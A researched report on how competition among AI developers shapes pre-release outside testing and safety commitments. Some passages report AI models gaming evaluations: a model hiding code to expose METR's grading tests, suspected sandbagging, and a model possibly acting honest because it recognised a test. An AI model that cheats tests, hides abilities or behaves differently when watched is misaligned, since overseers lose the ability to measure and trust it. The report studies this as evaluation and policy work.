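Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no difference between the two groups, which both chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time after the first round. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64 per cent. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

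The rules may partly explain why the higher risk made no difference. In every group, a player whose rival always chose Safe could score more on average by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds than by always choosing Safe. Even in the 90 per cent group, that player would win with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and would average about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

Looking for other patterns, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 70 per cent. But some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others. In a related analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

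The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Falling one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded people's first choices. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to choose it again more often when they were further ahead, which is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe is also how players got ahead.

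Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who copied their opponent's last move. If two such players start with the same choice, whether Safe or Unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race. One early decision could therefore influence how a whole industry behaves, although the simulation matched the volunteers' behaviour best when its players also made many near-random choices.

The volunteers are a rough stand-in for AI developers. They were 28 years old on average, and 44 per cent were from South Africa. They took part anonymously for about 20 minutes, with no colleagues, customers or regulators. Hallila's doubts about applying research on groups to companies apply at least as strongly to people playing alone. The setback harmed only the winner, whereas a real failure could harm many other people.

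Every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without one. It does offer some evidence that people become more reckless when a competitor is reckless. If executives do the same, one developer's decision to skip a test could lead its competitors to skip it too, even if none of them thinks the test is useless.

### Safety effort and outside information

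Most of these models predict that developers will take fewer precautions when a race is close, the prize for winning is large, and safety slows them down. They also suggest that a developer could be more careful if it has a comfortable lead, if its customers reward safety, or if its rivals are visibly careful too.

These models and experiments do not show whether competitive pressure narrows or widens the range of outside information that a safety team uses. In the models, a developer can make its system safer by moving more slowly, but it never has to find out what is wrong with the system. The volunteers in the experiments did not have to discover their risk of a setback either, because they could see it on the screen. A real safety team may think there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure when the true figure is 30 per cent, and an outsider may be the only person who can point out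 the mistake.

Competitive pressure may affect a developer's use of outside information differently depending on how long each source takes to use. If an outside tester needs three weeks with an unreleased model, the race models suggest that a developer in a close race would cut the test short. Published research takes less time to use, and a team that has lost staff or testing time might rely on it more. Safety effort could then fall while the number of outside sources stayed the same or rose.

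Developers also choose which questions to investigate. Delaying a launch hurts a developer more in a close race, so executives may prefer not to commission a test that could lead to a delay. Liability would give them a reason to commission it. The models don't include this decision, and studying it would require records of which outside tests developers considered, which they commissioned and how close their rivals were at the time.

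## Outside testing of AI models before release, 2022 to mid-2026

Many system cards name the outside testers who examined a model before its release, and some give dates. Several testers also publish their own reports. Readers can use these documents to compare how much time testers had and how closely they could examine the models, but developers rarely explain what they changed as a result.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

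OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack and comment on GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the release, partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. It also consulted forecasters on how the release might speed up such a race. They predicted that a further six-month delay or a quieter launch would reduce this effect. OpenAI did not say whether the forecasts influenced the release date.

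The forecasters were an unusual outside source because OpenAI asked them about the effects of competition rather than flaws in the model. A tester who finds a jailbreak gives the company a flaw to fix, but these forecasters were in effect advising it to sell its product later, which would have been expensive.

Outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so anything the red-teamers found in the last six weeks of testing came too late to affect the launch.

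OpenAI employees told the Washington Post for a July 2024 article that the company's internal team checking for catastrophic risks had squeezed its work into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Both accounts could be accurate because they describe different tests. Red-teamers might spend ten weeks collecting problems that an overworked safety team then has only a few days to sort through.

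### Days where GPT-4 had months

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change reckless.

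This is some of the most direct testimony that competition shortened tests at an AI developer, but the sources were unnamed. People who test a model may also know how much time they had without knowing why executives chose the release date.

TechBriefly (2025) repeats another detail from the report, that testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a flaw, with the same chance of finding it in each week they spend looking. They would have an 11 per cent chance of finding it within one week, 29 per cent within three weeks and 95 per cent within six months.

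Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. In the example above, testers who worked four times as fast would have a 37 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a week, so this would recover part of what they lost. Automation probably helps less with flaws that nobody has thought to look for, because someone must first decide what the automated test should measure.

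OpenAI also defended testing checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training is complete, saying they were nearly identical to the released models. A former technical employee called this bad practice. Testing checkpoints gives testers more time before a given launch date, but later training could change how the model behaves without anyone outside the company repeating the test.

The Financial Times also questioned whether OpenAI was still running some of its most demanding tests. The company had promised to train models on specialist data to see how much they could then help someone make a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this work, which needs custom datasets and outside experts, only with older, less capable models. If so, the newer models were tested less thoroughly, as well as for less time.

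The contrast between six months and a few days oversimplifies how long outside testers had. OpenAI recruited its GPT-4 experts over a long period and did not publish how long each of them had the model. METR, a research organisation that measures how well models work on their own, spent 15 days on o3 and o4-mini by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's. METR described this as a relatively short time, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It used only simple software to let the models take actions, and expected that more work would have produced higher scores.

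### How long testers had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the times that developers and testers have published. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, with human spot-checks and corrections, so small errors are possible. The list omits models for which nobody published a time.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
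| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited from August 2022 | Not published for each expert |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks by METR's count |
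| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
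| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times have risen in some cases and fallen in others. METR had about a week with OpenAI's models in late 2024 and early 2025, then two to three weeks with the next three in the table. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days. Comparing the same tester and developer over time gives a better idea of the change than comparing different kinds of tests, such as a month of red-teaming and a week of measuring how well a model writes software.

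Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR came closest to this with GPT-5. METR received the first version of the model 20 business days before release, but sent OpenAI preliminary results after 16 business days.

Short tests can leave a tester without a conclusion. After testing o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what either model could do. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received its first version of the model only 12 days before the launch and expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

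Developers may also have little time to act on what testers find. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI launched it, and delivered its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. The UK institute's test of Claude Opus 4.5 ended three or four days before the release. A few days might be enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain the model and test it again. If testers found a serious problem that late, executives would have to choose between delaying the launch and going ahead despite it.

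### Deeper access to the model

OpenAI widened outside testing for GPT-5. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes assessments of how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Some testers used versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Reading it helped them look for cases where the model was deliberately hiding its abilities.

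According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outsiders much more access than usual and that this made the evaluation more meaningful. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about how it had trained the model and whether it knew of evidence against METR's findings. METR called the evaluation a big step forward in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), partly because these answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading.

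The answers also made METR more dependent on the company it was testing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of nothing that contradicted the core results. METR assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. An outside tester can therefore receive more information and still be unable to detect the developer's mistakes.

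In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. It had also told METR about incidents during OpenAI's own use of the model. METR did not publish how long it had for the test, and it did not get a reliable measurement despite the deeper access.

METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, so its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its answers to reveal the tests METR was using to mark them.

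| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It also saw it as a good sign that OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour and shared what it knew. In METR's view, checking whether a future model had learned to hide such behaviour would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

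Greater access also came with limits on what METR could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on its nonpublic information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

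Outside assessors can also have financial ties to developers, though METR's are weaker than some others'. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free model access and usage from companies. If companies withdrew these, METR would have trouble testing unreleased models at all.

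OpenAI's clearest example of acting on outside advice concerns gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI had trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. The experiment was too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods over several weeks. It changed the final experiment in response to their feedback, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and it concerns the quality of a test rather than the decision to release the model.

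### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

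Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes. A company that had tested only its own models might not have noticed how much its approach differed from its rival's.

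OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely at the time. Anthropic had recently cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. It was thus trying to limit what a rival learned about building better models while still letting that rival look for hazards.

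This is a good example of more outside information becoming available under competitive pressure, and it fits Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that close rivals can gain from sharing information. But nobody knows whether the companies would have shared more with less competition. They also tested models already on sale, so neither had to let a competitor examine an unreleased product or risk delaying a launch because of what the competitor found.

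### Why developers limit access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divided a tester's access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the tester has.

With "black-box" access, a tester can only send the model questions and read its output, sometimes including the chain of thought. "Grey-box" access also lets the tester see some of the calculations inside the model or train it on new data. "White-box" access lets the tester see nearly all of these calculations and gives more control over the training. Each increase in access lets the tester look for abilities that questions alone might miss.

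The three parts depend on each other. A tester with a full description of the training data could work out which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, but would need time to design tests for them. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to write new tests or repeat failed ones. A short testing period can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since testers cannot check a surprising result.

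Charnock and colleagues describe several reasons for limiting outside testers' access. Testers might leak trade secrets or details that would help someone attack the model. Supervising them takes employees' time. Longer tests can interfere with a release date, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version.

Only some of these reasons come from rivalry. A company would want to keep instructions for attacking its safeguards secret even if it had no competitors. But Charnock and colleagues also mention that testers who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. This concern grows with the number of close rivals. It also makes the most experienced testers look the riskiest, because they have worked for the most developers.

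Other industries already manage similar risks of leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, reading rooms for sensitive documents, and software that lets testers study a model's internal calculations without copying the model. A developer could also appoint one employee to deal with testers. These arrangements would reduce the risk, but setting them up takes staff time, which is scarcest just before a launch.

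Brundage and colleagues are more concerned with who sets the conditions of testing. Developers write a separate contract with each tester, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI has published parts of its contracts, which treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

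One proposal is for independent experts to audit whole companies, with access to private records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, between launches, so that less of their work would have to fit into the last week before a release.

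### Red teams inside organisations

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with people who did. They included technology company employees, workers at outside testing firms and university researchers. More than half had under a year of experience. The study described three dynamics that made red teams less effective.

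Ren and colleagues describe "organisational resistance" to testing. Most participants in their study began work after developers had built the system, sometimes just before release, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. Testers at outside firms also faced pressure from clients who wanted a good result. At one firm, a tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win. At another, managers ordered testers to stop after they broke into the system behind a weather forecasting product.

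In "organisational mediocracy", managers aim for the minimum that regulators demand. One participant tested whether a model would repeat any of four to five thousand banned terms, so the developer learned little about other dangers. Another worked at an online shopping company that was content to have the second-worst compliance in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst. This resembles Cyert and March's account of organisations that set targets by comparing themselves with their peers.

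"Organisational inertia" arises because employees who know how colleagues trained and defended a model tend to attack it in the ways those colleagues expected. Experts can also miss problems. Psychologists helped one company build a therapy chatbot but didn't anticipate that users would lose patience with long questionnaires from a machine. A safety team that consults outside experts could therefore still miss a hazard that ordinary users would reveal.

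Only one participant directly linked a company's competitive position to its safety work. She thought that leading companies such as Microsoft and Baidu could put more staff and computing power into security, while those trying to catch up mainly wanted to avoid mistakes and keep their users. She worked in online shopping and was describing other companies, so this is an informed opinion rather than a first-hand observation of an AI developer. Ren and colleagues also did not compare organisations under different levels of pressure. They do show how managers can weaken a test without shortening it, which data on testing times would not reveal.

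### Testers who cannot keep up

By July 2026, some testers were complaining that they had days with a model instead of the weeks they once had. They also had to share a single connection to it, with a cap on each tester's use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Such a cap can limit testing as much as the number of days does.

METR's suite for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contained 170 tasks, and extra computation helped only modestly beyond 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) per attempt. A tester who made six attempts at each task, using 5 million tokens each time, would use 5.1 billion tokens. At 1 million tokens a minute, this would take about three and a half days. If four testers shared that rate equally, each would need about two weeks, so a week of access would let each finish only about half the work.

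Tests have also become more expensive. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against governments. Testers who cannot afford this must use older tests on which most leading models already score highly, so they might learn little from extra testing time.

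Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said several of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. He said testers have to stay on good terms with a company. This need could affect which tests they propose and how strongly they word a warning, even if no one at the company threatens them.

### Competition and the other explanations

Competitive pressure is a plausible reason for short tests. The Financial Times's sources and the employees who described the GPT-4o launch both linked reduced testing to the rush to release. But METR had more time to test GPT-5 than it did to test o1-preview a year earlier, and there is little reason to think OpenAI's rivals had become less of a threat. Competitive pressure alone evidently does not determine how long a test lasts.

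Automation explains some of the reduction in a developer's own testing, since a company can easily rerun the same tests on each new version. It explains less about outside testing. Apollo had difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 because it needed to develop new experiments, and running old ones faster would not have solved this. The size of the change between models also matters. Charnock and colleagues think that basic access may be enough for a minor update, so a two-week test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could be more adequate than a three-week test of GPT-5.

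More frequent releases leave outside testers less time for each model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 came 73 days after that. A test of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days, so a team testing only Anthropic's models would have spent half of the first interval and more than a third of the second on testing. With several developers releasing at this rate, the few specialist organisations would need many more staff.

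Companies may release models more often because their rivals do, so frequent releases may not be a completely separate explanation from competition. If so, comparing only companies with the same release schedule would hide part of the effect of competition. Competition may also partly explain the shortage of testers, because developers who would benefit from a larger supply could pay to train more, but may prefer to spend the money on their next model.

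Short testing periods are a bigger problem when models can recognise or cheat on tests, but this behaviour does not explain why the periods are short. Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have seemed honest because it knew it was being evaluated. Testers need more time to rule this out, so a developer interested only in accurate results would have reason to lengthen tests as its models improved. Instead, the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days in just over four months. Anthropic said the Sonnet 4.5 testing was arranged at fairly short notice.

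Competition is more clearly connected with the length of tests than with the number of testers. OpenAI consulted several specialist organisations about GPT-5, and both the British and American institutes examined Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Adding another tester need not delay a launch if all the testers work during the same week. Giving each of them another month is much more likely to delay it, so a developer in a close race can use many outside testers more easily than it can wait for them to finish.

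## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do, 2023 to 2026

Much of the outside testing of AI models began as a voluntary promise. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They did not say how long the tests would last or what result would stop a release.

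At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. They made a vaguer promise about outside testing, which was to consider the results where they thought it appropriate.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic later described its framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

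OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risks from low to critical. The company would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk stayed critical. It also promised that independent auditors would check its evaluations. By April 2025 OpenAI had replaced this promise with outside testing, and would decide for itself what testing each release needed. Few organisations could have done the audits, so the change doesn't by itself show that competition weakened the promise.

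These stopping rules depended mainly on the company's own models. But by early 2025, a footnote to Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI gave rivals a more prominent place when it revised its framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer's model has reached a high or critical level of that dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reaches the high level if it could help someone with only basic training to make a known biological weapon.

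OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to another developer only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI summarised the clause in its announcement as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that some criticism of the new framework focused on this line.

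The condition about overall risk is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose an attacker who wants help with a weapon has a 60 per cent chance of getting it from a careless rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards currently limit the chance to 5 per cent on its own model, and the company is considering looser ones that would allow 50 per cent. The attacker's chance of getting help from at least one model would be:

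| | Strict safeguards at OpenAI | Looser safeguards at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No rival has such a model | 5% | 50% |
| Any attack that beats OpenAI's safeguards also beats the rival's | 60% | 60% |
| The two companies' safeguards fail independently | 62% | 80% |

The looser safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's. Loosening them would add no risk if the same attacks worked on both models, but it would add a good deal if the safeguards failed independently. Someone would have to try the same attacks on both models to find out which is true. A safety team that did this might also learn about weaknesses in its own model, so the clause could lead to useful outside information.

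But some safeguards are hard to test from outside. A developer may watch for suspicious accounts or limit who can use a model for biology, and a rival's safety team would see only part of this. The team would see even less of how the developer protects a model that only the developer's employees use.

The clause also sets no fixed minimum. OpenAI has to stay above the other developer's level, which could be very low. If several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful one with a comparable model could set the standard for all of them, within whatever limit they placed on overall risk.

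### What replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates the safety work Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic would not commit to adopting the recommended measures by itself.

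The work Anthropic plans to do regardless of what rivals do includes keeping its existing protections against misuse and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and says a public roadmap should help staff find time for it.

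The commitments that refer to competitors are in an appendix. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
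| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor has not made a strong safety argument | No promise to delay in the appendix |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

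The old pledge would have been hardest to keep in a close race with a careless competitor, and the new appendix contains no promise to delay in that situation. In the race models, a developer is also most tempted to cut corners in such a race. The last row could improve practice, since a competitor's better safeguard raises Anthropic's target, much as Cyert and March would predict.

The number of competitors also affects whether Anthropic has to act. If each one has an 80 per cent chance of making a strong public case for its safety, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is 51 per cent with three competitors, 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten. As more companies catch up, Anthropic becomes less likely to be required to match them, even if the typical competitor is as careful as before.

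Anthropic kept its commitments about competitors in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in less than five months. By then it had changed its definition of "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research has plausibly caused. Anthropic measures that doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. If that fastest pace was above the 2018 to 2024 average, progress must speed up more than it did under the earlier definition to qualify.

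Other developers have written similar conditions into their frameworks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned in its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In Meta's framework, published the same month, the strictest rule was to stop development of models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so the rule might not apply if a competitor's model could already do the same harm.

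### Looking for evidence about rivals, and checking it

Missing evidence about rivals has opposite effects on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unchanged if it cannot confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic, by contrast, does not have to delay under the appendix if it cannot show either that it is clearly ahead or that its competitors are all careful.

This affects what each company gains by investigating its competitors. Executives at OpenAI who wanted looser safeguards would have to find evidence against a competitor. Executives at Anthropic who wanted to avoid a delay might prefer not to look closely at how careful competitors were, since strong evidence could only add to the company's duties under the appendix. But they would have a reason to look if they wanted to argue that other companies' models already posed most of the danger, because the risk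 report would then have to compare those companies with Anthropic.

Such clauses could also encourage developers to publish more. A company that wanted Anthropic to match its precautions could release detailed evidence about them, which would make it harder for Anthropic to say that it didn't know about them. This is an inference from the wording, and no developer is known to have published evidence for this reason.

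Outsiders have a limited role in checking what a developer believes about its rivals. OpenAI's advisory panel may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence it receives, but does not have to. The company promises to share information showing that its safeguards are stronger than the rival's, but does not explicitly promise to publish the evidence that the rival was careless.

When Anthropic's rules require a full external review, the reviewer gets a nearly complete copy of the risk report and 30 days to comment. The reviewer can publish objections, including to the company's reasoning about competitors, but sees only Anthropic's information about them, not their own records. Anthropic also plans to hire an outsider about once a year to check that it followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

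METR was assessing Anthropic by late 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR among its assessors. An evaluator embedded in both companies might recognise a false claim that one made about the other, but could correct it only if its agreements with both allowed this.

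### Would restraint leave the field to others?

Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, it says, the least careful would determine how fast the industry moved and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could result in "a world that is less safe". Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, so it was responding to what it expected competitors to do.

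A dispute from the same period partly supports the argument. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so the government did not simply replace a careful company with a careless one. Anthropic's app topped Apple's download charts within days, which suggests that restraint can attract some customers while it loses others.

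Critics reply that every developer can make the same argument. Three companies might each be willing to keep strict safeguards if the other two did, but want proof before they commit. If none goes first, all three can relax their rules and truthfully blame the others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He also writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments.

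Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, puts more of the blame on the companies. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. A law that applied to every developer would address Anthropic's worry about acting alone, at least within the country that passed it. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

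The developers' argument is strongest when a careless rival is level with a careful one. It is weaker as a reason to drop a promise in advance, because a company that could be relied on to hold back might have persuaded others to do the same, as happens in the Chicago race model. Anthropic was still able to unilaterally delay training a new model in November 2026, after giving up the pledge.

### Late system cards and public criticism

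Any developer that judges its rivals on public evidence relies on their system cards, which have sometimes come late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its card that August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its card. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. It had already missed its own deadline in May for a finished safety framework. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless, though he accepted that other developers' practices, including his own employer's, had problems too. xAI published a card about six weeks after the launch.

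The criticism may have helped, but xAI may have been planning to publish anyway. Competitors also have a commercial reason to criticise each other and little to lose by doing so. Strong peer pressure should have made companies publish before a launch, when the information could still affect someone's decision to use the model. Even so, employees of rival companies publicly pointed out the missing card, and this kind of attention makes it harder for a developer to quietly stop publishing cards.

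A late model card also makes it harder to apply safety rules that depend on what rivals do. In the weeks after the launch, a safety team at another company could have found very little public evidence about Grok 4's safeguards, and could not have told whether they were weak or xAI just hadn't described them. A company looking for a reason to relax its own rules might be tempted to assume they were weak.

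Competition for staff may be a more effective source of pressure. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few recruits have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression of its importance. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company improves the others, and the quoted passage names no practice that spread this way.

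### Rating the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) compares the written commitments of 12 developers. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

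The "peer ceiling" is the average of the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80 and 20 on two equally important criteria, and another scored 10 and 60, their averages would be 50 and 35. A company that copied the best of both would average 70. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling was 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median score |
|---|---|---|
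| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

A typical company could therefore have tripled its score by adopting what its competitors had already promised. Its failure to do so is evidence against strong peer pressure, although frameworks were new and copying takes time. The gap was widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still immature. Such borrowing explains how one company could score well on governance, but not why the others didn't follow. They may have held back because a risk officer or auditor with real authority would restrict how executives could respond to a competitor.

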